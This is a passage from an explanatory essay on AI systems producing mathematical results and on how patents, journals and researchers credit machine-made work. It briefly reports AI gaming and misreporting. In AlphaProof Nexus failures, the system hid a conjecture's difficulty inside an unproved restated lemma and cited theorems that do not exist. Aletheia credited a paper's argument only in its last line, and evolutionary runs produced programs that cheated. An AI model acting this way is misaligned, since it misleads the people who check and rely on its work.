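Aletheia ran from December 2 to 9, 2025. Most of the mathematicians who first read its answers did not specialize in the relevant fields, so they focused on discarding bad answers quickly. They passed 27 to the team's experts. The team also had to determine whether each correct proof answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

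Checking that a problem is stated as intended can be hard. For Problem 75, Bloom's site had accurately copied the statement from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. Aletheia solved the misstated version, and Lean would have accepted a correct proof of either version.

Problem 333 shows how a claim of novelty can go wrong. It concerns sparse sets of whole numbers, meaning sets whose share of the first N numbers shrinks towards zero as N grows. Erdős asked whether, for every sparse set A, there is a set B with far fewer than √N members up to N such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B. To produce every number up to N in this way, B would need at least a constant times √N members, because k numbers have only about k²/2 different sums. For the numbers up to a million, it would need more than 1,400.

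The answer is no, and it follows from a paper that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977. They proved that for almost every choice of n numbers from the first N, B must have at least

min(n / log N, √N / 2)

members. If A consists of a billion numbers from the first quadrillion, it contains only one number in a million. But the formula still gives about 16 million members for B, which is half of √N. To get an infinite set, one puts together sparse blocks of this kind at rapidly growing values of N. The paper refers to this step only as a familiar process, which may be one reason why nobody had connected it with the problem.

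While Feng and colleagues were still checking Aletheia's answers, people on social media celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for "solving" Problem 333. Aletheia had already identified the 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman, and the team corrected the claim. Aletheia's answer had repeated the paper's argument but named Erdős and Newman only in a reference in the last line, so a reader who stopped earlier might have taken the argument for the model's own.

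Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, had already made a similar mistake in October 2025, when he announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only located published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and Weil's post soon disappeared. In another case, described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that selected China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

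Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians rarely duplicate each other's published work in this way. Their explanation is that many of these solutions are so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them. For instance, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seemed not to know about the question. The team thinks it plausible that people also found the remaining solutions years ago and never bothered to publish them.

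Aletheia's best result was probably its solution to Problem 1051, which the team tentatively calls slightly non-trivial. Aletheia, another Gemini system and several mathematicians later generalized the solution in a research paper on when rapidly converging infinite series have irrational sums.

### Nine formal statements out of 353

Google DeepMind's next run avoided flawed proofs by working in Lean from the start. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus. A user gives it a Lean file that contains a conjecture and, where the proof should be, the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap for the time being. The system then tries to remove every gap:

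1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file. Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again.
2. The model can send individual gaps to AlphaProof, an older system trained on olympiad problems, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.
3. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model writes down what it has learned, and the draft goes into a database.
4. A cheaper model compares drafts in pairs and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Later sessions draw on these ratings when they choose earlier drafts to learn from.

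The ratings are used to compare incomplete drafts, because Lean only checks whether a proof is complete, and almost every draft of a hard proof is incomplete. Koza didn't need such ratings, because even a poor filter gets a score. The ratings are guesses about which drafts are promising, but a bad guess only wastes effort, because Lean still checks whether the final proof is correct.

Problem 125 illustrates these steps. It concerns two sets: the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of one member from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. In one session the model conjectured that they don't, and divided the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three. The model rated the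 fourth as too big a step and broke it up by looking at places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, since the sums leave large gaps there. AlphaProof then proved all the remaining pieces, which settled a question that had been open since 1996.

The team ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean by then, and stopped each search after 3,000 sessions. The system settled nine, or 2.5 percent. In a separate run on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, it proved 44, or 9 percent.

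People can disagree about how many problems a system has solved even when its proofs are machine-checked. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, and they count four of those as unambiguously solved. Whether a fifth is solved depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two are still open, because the system settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

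Each success cost a few hundred dollars, but this excludes the 344 searches that failed. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was a significant expense. Others have adopted the same convention. *h1* (2026), which tests a different proving system on some of these problems, reports no cost for the 16 attempts at Problem 125 because they all failed.

After the run, the team tried a much simpler system on the nine solved statements. It had no database, ratings or AlphaProof, and let the language model and Lean go back and forth many times. It solved all nine and was cheaper on most of them, although the full system cost between a fifth and a half as much on the two hardest. The comparison is limited because it covers only problems the full system had already solved. The simple system might have solved others on the list that the full one missed.

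Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a sample of failures, which is rarely done. Often the system had moved the entire difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the conjecture in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other drafts it relied on "well-known" theorems that don't exist. An ordinary-language proof with either fault could look convincing.

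### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model disproved one of the most famous conjectures among them. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing gives n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point inside it has four neighbors at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

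A finer grid gives even more pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, one unit is five steps, and each point has 12 partners. Four are in its row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². The total is about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√325, each point has 24 partners, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1 + 324, 36 + 289 and 100 + 225), and the total is about 12n.

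A well-chosen spacing makes the number of partners grow without limit as n increases, but only very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and specifically that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the model's counterexample as an infinite family of arrangements of n points with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The gain may be too small to notice at ordinary values of n. If δ were 0.01, getting ten times as many partners per point would take 10^100 times as many points. But the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so any fixed δ above zero refutes it.

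No finite number of arrangements contradicts the conjecture, so scoring them one by one, as AlphaEvolve would, could not have settled the question. Settling it required a proof that the advantage persists for larger and larger n. Outside mathematicians checked that proof and explained it in a companion paper.

Bloom had long objected to using his website to measure AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure. But he and Adamczewski call the solutions to this problem and two others from his site a "watershed moment", because mathematicians had written many papers on each problem. The disproof has since led Bloom and three colleagues to show that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers.

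### Ten results for $2,000

The two other famous problems were among those in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on August 1, 2026. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, had found results on ten problems. No one had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. One is Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns convex shapes in a space with a regular grid of points, where the shape's center of mass lies on a grid point and no other grid point is inside. The model determined the largest volume such a shape can have in any number of dimensions. Other results improved the limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and disproved a conjecture about infinite groups.

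People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. According to noze, the release lists 12 main statements in Lean. A reader can therefore check that the proofs establish the right theorems by reading 12 statements rather than 249 pages.

OpenAI estimates that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's wording describes a total, though the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took it to be the cost per problem. Astra's prices are about twice as high, which would make the total about $4,000, or $400 per result.

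OpenAI calls the ten problems a "selection" and, as Willison noted, didn't disclose how many others the model had failed to solve. The figure of $400 per success leaves out the cost of those failures, which could be large. A pre-release version of the same model cost roughly $10,000 per success on FrontierMath Erdős, where failed attempts were included. Some of the difference may come from the choice of problems and the extra work of writing in Lean.

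### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a newer, unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis is about the points where the zeta function equals zero, whose positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The October result showed that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas previously nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

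According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI asked the model to try about 4,000 problems. In the prompt, OpenAI told it to resolve each problem and present a full solution, even if the problem was "open". Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9.3 percent. The 372 include partial results, which raises the figure. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published only what it judged significant, so the count may leave out lesser problems the model solved.

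Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model generated some of the problems itself, because those problems are very specific or go against what experts believed. If so, the list did not consist entirely of known open problems, and a success rate for it would not measure how often the model solves such problems.

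About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to the repository. In November, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put the share at about 45 percent of the papers. Readers have to find any mistakes in the rest, and the first surfaced within a day. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation.

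Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and mathematicians had every incentive to find more, but reading takes time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The writing also made checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them by email.

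Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This seems a modest request, since the company must already have the list. Outsiders could use it to see whether the failures cluster in certain fields, and to retest the same problems when a new model appears. They could also work out how much time each success took once the failures are counted. The reported average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result excludes the time spent on the thousands of failures.

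### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Later in October, AI systems overturned an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for more than two decades. The assumption concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each either true or false. The puzzle consists of three-part clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist.

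Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps for n variables, or about 10³⁰ steps for 100 variables. Cleverer methods had reduced this to roughly 1.3ⁿ, or a few hundred billion steps for 100 variables. Each improvement made the base smaller but left the number of variables in the exponent. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this was unavoidable because, for some fixed c greater than 1, every algorithm needs at least cⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles.

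Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16, 2026, with no human input. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis by its own AI. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

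The "o(n)" in Anthropic's title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For example, with 10,000 variables, an exponent of √n would reduce 2^10,000 steps to 2^100, though an exponent can grow more slowly than n while staying much closer to it. The result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because even 2^√n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, and proving them equal would require an algorithm whose running time is bounded by such a power. The result also doesn't mean that the new algorithm beats existing software on puzzles of practical size.

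Computer scientists had shown that many problems have no fast algorithm if the hypothesis, or a stronger version called SETH, is true. Both are now known to be false, so the immediate effect is that those theorems no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. A recent example is a paper by Saha, Xu and Ye, which showed that if SETH is true, finding the two points farthest apart in a set takes quadratic time in certain high-dimensional spaces. OpenAI had listed the paper among the work that its unit distance proof inspired.

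### A list with a checker for every problem

After a laboratory announces that it has solved a problem, it is difficult to establish how hard people had already tried. Epoch AI therefore asked mathematicians for problems they had tried and failed to solve, and published them as a benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the problems are sorted into several tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions.

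The solution to each problem is hard to find but easy for a program to check. One example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody knew whether one existed. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are far too many possible grids to search blindly.

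In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution to one problem by three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. The same month, Epoch AI credited a solution to a problem about a symmetry group called M23 to the people who had used AI to find it, because one of them said that separating their contribution from the AI's would be practically impossible. On September 16 Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and applied it to several problems.

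Under the old rule, a joint solution counted as human. Epoch AI now recommends counting it as an AI solution when an analysis allows only two categories, so the AI total can rise even if no new problems are solved.

The list has also changed, from 50 problems at the end of July to 49 after the September update. Epoch AI has removed five problems since March. Two had checkers that might have rejected a correct answer, and a third may have no answer small enough to check. Epoch AI removed the other two because they weren't important enough, and at least one of them already had an AI-generated solution. Removing a problem as too minor after an AI has solved it is defensible, but it lowers the AI score and leaves a harder list.

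A perfect score is probably impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems can't be solved in the required form. For example, if a problem asks for an object that doesn't exist, proving that it doesn't exist earns no credit. On a list of 50, the highest possible score would be between 30 and 45.

Epoch AI's website used to display failed attempts by AI systems alongside the successes. It stopped doing so on June 27, 2026.

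## Do patent offices and journals accept machine-made results?

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts itself, without a referee's approval. Patent offices and journals decide both whether a result is good enough and whether their rules allow it if a machine produced it. Evolved designs have been good enough for a patent since at least 2005, when Koza and two colleagues received one for controllers. But nearly everywhere, the rules require a person to be named as the inventor or author.

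### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American physicist and computer scientist, spent years trying to change this for patents. His earlier "Creativity Machine" used one neural network to generate ideas and a second to judge their usefulness, according to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*, so it resembles the search loop. Thaler says a later system, DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), came up with two products, a food container with a fractal surface and a light that flashes to attract rescuers. In July 2019 he applied for US patents on both, naming DABUS as the only inventor and maintaining that no person had contributed to the ideas.

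The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) treated the applications as incomplete because they named no human inventor. Thaler sued and lost. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit based its ruling on the wording of the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that normally means a human being in American statutes. The Act also refers to this individual as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires a sworn statement of what the inventor believes. Thaler objected that the Act forbids refusing a patent because of how someone made the invention. The judges replied that this passage concerns obviousness, not who can be an inventor. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

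The UK Supreme Court also held, in December 2023, that an inventor must be a natural person. A British application that names no human inventor now counts as withdrawn, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in March 2026, according to The Japan News' *AI Can't Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications* (2026). South Africa did grant a patent, but without examining the invention's merits. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a compromise that named Thaler as the inventor "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". Thaler told R&D World that "DABUS is not a prompting system" and that nobody had asked whether the wording was accurate.

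These cases are poor evidence about what machines can invent. The American and British patent offices did not dispute Thaler's account of how the inventions arose, so neither country's judges examined it. The judges also did not decide whether the container and the light were new or non-obvious. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the British judgment, stressed that the appeal was not about whether advances made autonomously by machines should be patentable (quoted in NIPC Law, *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS*, 2023).

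### What the human inventor must contribute

Thaler's application failed because he refused to name a person as the inventor. The American judges expressly left open whether an engineer who uses a search program can patent the result in their own name. The patent office has since given two answers.

Its first was USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). It required a "significant contribution" from a person, judged by the Pannu factors, a test that courts had developed for deciding which of several people are joint inventors. Someone working alone with an AI system had to contribute significantly to every claim in the patent. The guidance gave some indication of what would qualify:

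- Giving an AI system a problem was not enough, though writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution could be.
- Recognizing that the output was a good invention was not necessarily enough, especially if its value would be apparent to any ordinary practitioner.
- Making a significant change to the output could be enough, and so, in some cases, could a successful experiment with it.
- Designing, building or training a system to get a particular solution to a specific problem could also be enough.

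The last of these fits Koza's group well, since its members themselves set up the search for the controllers. The 2024 guidance also applied to older patents, and the group would have had a good case under it.

The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) argues that the Pannu factors are for sorting out the contributions of several people, so they don't apply when one person works with a machine. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and the only inventorship issue for a lone user is whether that person conceived the invention. Conception means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", clear enough that making the invention would take only ordinary skill. A general goal or a research plan doesn't qualify.

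This standard is hard to apply to a design like Chenna and Hashemi's pixelated chip filters. Before the search, the engineers know which frequencies the filter should pass, but that is only a goal. Afterwards, they can describe every pixel well enough for a foundry to manufacture the filter. They can't explain why the layout works, but this may not matter, because the test is whether an inventor can describe the invention in detail. It is less clear whether someone who reads a finished layout off a screen has formed the idea in their own mind. The 2024 guidance suggested that reading and appreciating the output might not be enough. The 2025 guidance allows AI systems to "generate ideas" for "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", but it assumes that a human did conceive it.

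A strict reading of the new test could leave some machine-made designs with no inventor. For example, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where over six months it designed more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins and beat the previous cost benchmark by 40 percent. People improved the reagents and decided when to show the model a relevant preprint. But according to R&D World, the model had proposed the most important change of reagent before it saw that preprint. Nobody filed for a patent. If Ginkgo had tried to patent that one change, it's hard to see which of its employees could have claimed to have conceived it.

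In practice the difficulty will seldom come up, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Applicants have good reason to name someone and little to gain from describing in detail what the software did.

### Why patent counts don't count machine inventions

Patent registers list filters designed by engineers and filters produced by search programs alike under human names. A DABUS-style invention filed under its owner's name would look like any other entry. R&D World reports that companies already patent AI-assisted discoveries and list only their scientists as inventors. In 2020, for example, MIT researchers used a neural network to screen more than 100 million compounds and found that halicin, a failed diabetes drug, works as an antibiotic. The resulting patent filings name human inventors.

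Published totals of "AI patents" don't measure how many machine-made inventions have been patented, because they cover patents on AI technology. Esfandiari (2026) reports on one such annual count in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*. It would include a patent on a new way to train a chatbot even if people did all the work, but would presumably omit Koza's machine-designed controllers. A simple multiplier couldn't correct these totals, since nobody knows what share of ordinary patents began as the output of a search.

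### Machine-written papers under review

Peer reviewers have judged several machine-written papers without knowing which ones they were. In early 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist in this way. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code to test it, and writes the paper. The version tested used automated search to explore a branching tree of experiments, and a language model helped to choose which branches to extend.

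Sakana's staff selected three of the system's papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the submissions might be machine-written. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, high enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as agreed with the organizers beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether such papers belong in the scientific record.

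The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, compared with about 32 percent at the main conference. At a 70 percent acceptance rate, three typical papers would average about two acceptances and have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one. The AI Scientist had one paper accepted, so it did slightly worse than a typical entrant even after people had picked its best work, though three papers are far too few to measure its ability. The accepted paper reported that a training technique had failed to help, which suited a workshop devoted to negative results. Sakana's own staff found citation errors in the papers and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

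The startup Intology later announced that a paper by its system Zochi had qualified for the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for language research that accepted about a fifth of submissions. People checked the results and prepared the figures. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford held Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI system as first author and also used AI reviewers. It accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. Acceptance there is weaker evidence of quality than in the other tests, because the AI reviewers may share the AI authors' blind spots.

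These tests also take up reviewers' time. Sakana had asked for permission, but Intology and another startup, Autoscience, submitted machine-written papers to ICLR workshops in 2025 without asking. Some academics complained that the companies were using unpaid reviewers for publicity.

### Publication rules

Agents4Science was an exception to the usual rule on authorship. Since 2023, *Nature*, *Science* and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, have refused to recognize AI systems as authors, because an author has to take responsibility for the work. People may use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for any errors. The preprint server arXiv also doesn't accept AI systems as authors. In October 2025, its computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review before submission, after a surge of submissions that AI had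 made easy to write.

Journal papers, like patents, carry a person's name whatever the machine did. But a journal that requires disclosure gives readers some record of the machine's part, which the patent register doesn't. The quality of the journal's record depends on the authors' honesty.

Journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, Scientific American reported from a meeting about AI's effects on mathematics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, called for action on these problems. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, sees "fantastic possibilities" in honest use of AI as a research assistant but describes most of what is happening as "a total mess", according to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

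### The Fields medalists' letter

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. The work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of hearing about their approach and copying it. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

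Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They do not dispute that AI can solve major problems, but argue that mathematicians set problems for more than the answers. Solving a famous problem, they say, used to be a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. Students also developed their skills by working on problems, whether or not they solved them. The medalists fear that if companies treat problems as benchmarks and rush to announce answers, the answers will come without the ideas, proper credit or the training. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a signatory, compared getting answers this way to being airdropped on the summit of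 Everest, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

More than 7,000 people added their names within a week. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, points out that Tao's signature drew particular attention because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in an OpenAI promotional video.

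Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians see it that way, but others, Gowers included, want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong.

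Two sharper replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He sees a machine-checked proof as one more tool of this kind. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but blames the profession's incentives. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of papers, so he thinks it would be strange to "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at producing them.

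Doğan's point is strong, and it also applies to the medalists' remedy, since a journal that wanted explanation could insist on it. Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful to people who haven't understood its proof. But few open problems in pure mathematics have an immediate use, so for most of them the ideas in the proof are a large part of the value.

The early evidence on whether those ideas are lost is mixed. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that a machine's answer can lead to new work, but outside mathematicians had first checked and explained it. Doing the same for hundreds of manuscripts at once would take an enormous effort. According to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), some researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that AI companies can't collect them, and others publish early for fear of being beaten. Both habits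 make it harder for people to build on each other's ideas.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by helping to assemble an independent committee of mathematicians, which drew up guidelines for how laboratories should publish their results. The company says it followed all but one of them when it released the 722 manuscripts, Hindustan Times reported. The exception was the committee's request that laboratories stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use, which OpenAI refused.

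## How much of the credit belongs to the search?

A patent or a paper names the people behind a result but rarely records how much of it was their work. When automated search finds a result, part of the credit may belong to the selection loop, which picks out the candidates to build on. In newer systems, part may also belong to a language model trained on a great deal of material about the subject. Researchers can estimate each contribution by removing one part of a system and running it again, or by comparing the system with a much simpler one.

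### What people supply

In practice, people define the problem for AlphaEvolve and also supply some of the method for solving it. A diagram by Novikov and colleagues shows a simpler division, in which people define "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?".

People begin by choosing a problem that suits the method. Gómez-Serrano and Tao suggested problems for AlphaEvolve's first test and advised on how to formulate them. People then choose a representation and the building blocks. In Koza and Poli's *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, the user must supply the programs' primitive ingredients and the fitness measure. Koza notes that many of his 76 results used representations that engineers in the field already used, such as the lens prescription. Such a notation contains knowledge of the field. A random row in a prescription describes a possible lens surface, so the search spends little time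 on objects that aren't lenses.

Sometimes people help the search more directly. Sipper, Azaria and colleagues write in *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond* that their evolved game players became human-competitive after the researchers had "imbued the evolutionary process with human intelligence".

In the matrix multiplication search, the language model wrote the penalty that favored whole and half numbers, but Novikov and colleagues had asked in the prompt for nearly whole numbers. They also got better results for some matrix sizes by adding their own ideas to the starting program, though the search that found the 48-multiplication scheme started from a simple program.

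People also write the evaluator and choose which result to report. A group that runs a search 40 times and publishes the best run has added its own round of selection.

### Why nobody has measured Koza's ratio

Koza's A/I ratio would express all this in one number by dividing what the machine delivers (A) by what people put in (I). Koza's *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (2000) already listed "high A/I ratio" among its keywords. Neither quantity has units, and even if both did, the ratio would still have three problems.

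One difficulty is deciding what counts as human input. Koza's filter search relied on SPICE, which engineers had written for other purposes. If SPICE's 217,000 lines of code are counted, I is enormous. If they are left out because they already existed, I shrinks to a few pages of settings. The decision is even harder with language models, because they learn from much of what people have written about a subject.

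Reusing a system also changes how much of the credit belongs to the search. Suppose a group spends a year building a system and one day setting up each problem. The first result takes over a year of human work, but after 365 results the average is two days. The ratio has risen more than a hundredfold, although the search and the kind of problem are the same.

Finally, the contributions don't sum to 100 percent. The filter work finds nothing if either SPICE or the search is removed, so each could be given all of the credit. A controlled experiment can measure only how much worse the result becomes when one part is missing and the rest stays the same.

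### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of experiment an ablation. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, matrix multiplication and fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one. They removed evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time, so no improvement could build on an earlier one. They removed context by leaving the problem-specific material out of the prompt.

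On the matrix task they tried three further changes: using only a small language model, limiting edits to one part of the program, and switching off a feature that lets the model improve its own instructions.

Every change made the results worse, which is good evidence that evolution, the context people wrote and the stronger language model each contributed something. It is harder to tell how much each contributed, because the results are curves of a combined score, averaged over three runs, and nobody can convert that score into multiplications saved. The developers also chose both tasks from those on which AlphaEvolve had set records.

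The version without evolution may also have been a weak baseline. It kept editing the same crude program, and a language model that writes a complete solution from scratch might do better. Several groups have since compared open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve with baselines of that kind.

### Simple methods on a $20 budget

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. In the first, a language model writes many programs independently and the researcher keeps the best. In the second, the model writes a batch of programs, receives a random selection of those that ran without crashing, and writes another batch. Neither method favors high-scoring programs until the final choice.

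Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. All three used prompts with little expert advice and models from the Gemini 2.5 family, whose training data ended before Google published AlphaEvolve's results. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. A careless setup probably doesn't explain these results, because ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs and the system comes from Sakana AI, where Risi works and Gideoni was an intern.

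One of the experiment's two weaknesses is that ShinkaEvolve got only one run per problem, and single runs can be misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks. On one task, planning data transfers between cloud data centers, the method that did worst on a typical run did best when the methods were compared by their best of 40 runs.

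The budget was also too small for at least one problem. On the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. A tie between methods that are all far from the record is little evidence of which would reach it first.

People's choices affected the results more than the search method did. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes the best known score and a list of expert hints. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

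Another problem is to lower the upper bound on a constant from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem lowered the bound roughly 20 times as much as the original search had, though the methods still had to search the larger class.

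Independent sampling doesn't always match evolutionary search. It matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions, in only two of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. The batch method, which shows the model its earlier attempts, matched or beat AIDE in six.

### Paying by the token

Many comparisons give each method the same number of candidates, which favors evolution. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and usually some earlier ones, while a prompt for an independent attempt contains only the task. Language-model companies charge for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes, so the longer prompt costs more.

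In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in 600 evolutionary runs and compared the results with thousands of independent samples per task. The table gives the range across three evolutionary methods, after the group removed programs that cheated.

| Task | Cost of an evolved candidate relative to an independent one | Evolution's advantage with equal candidates | Evolution's advantage with equal tokens |
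| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing points so that no three form a small triangle | 6.0 times | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | 5.8 times | 2–6% | −1 to 5% |
| Packing circles | 4.6 times | 2–4% | 1–4% |
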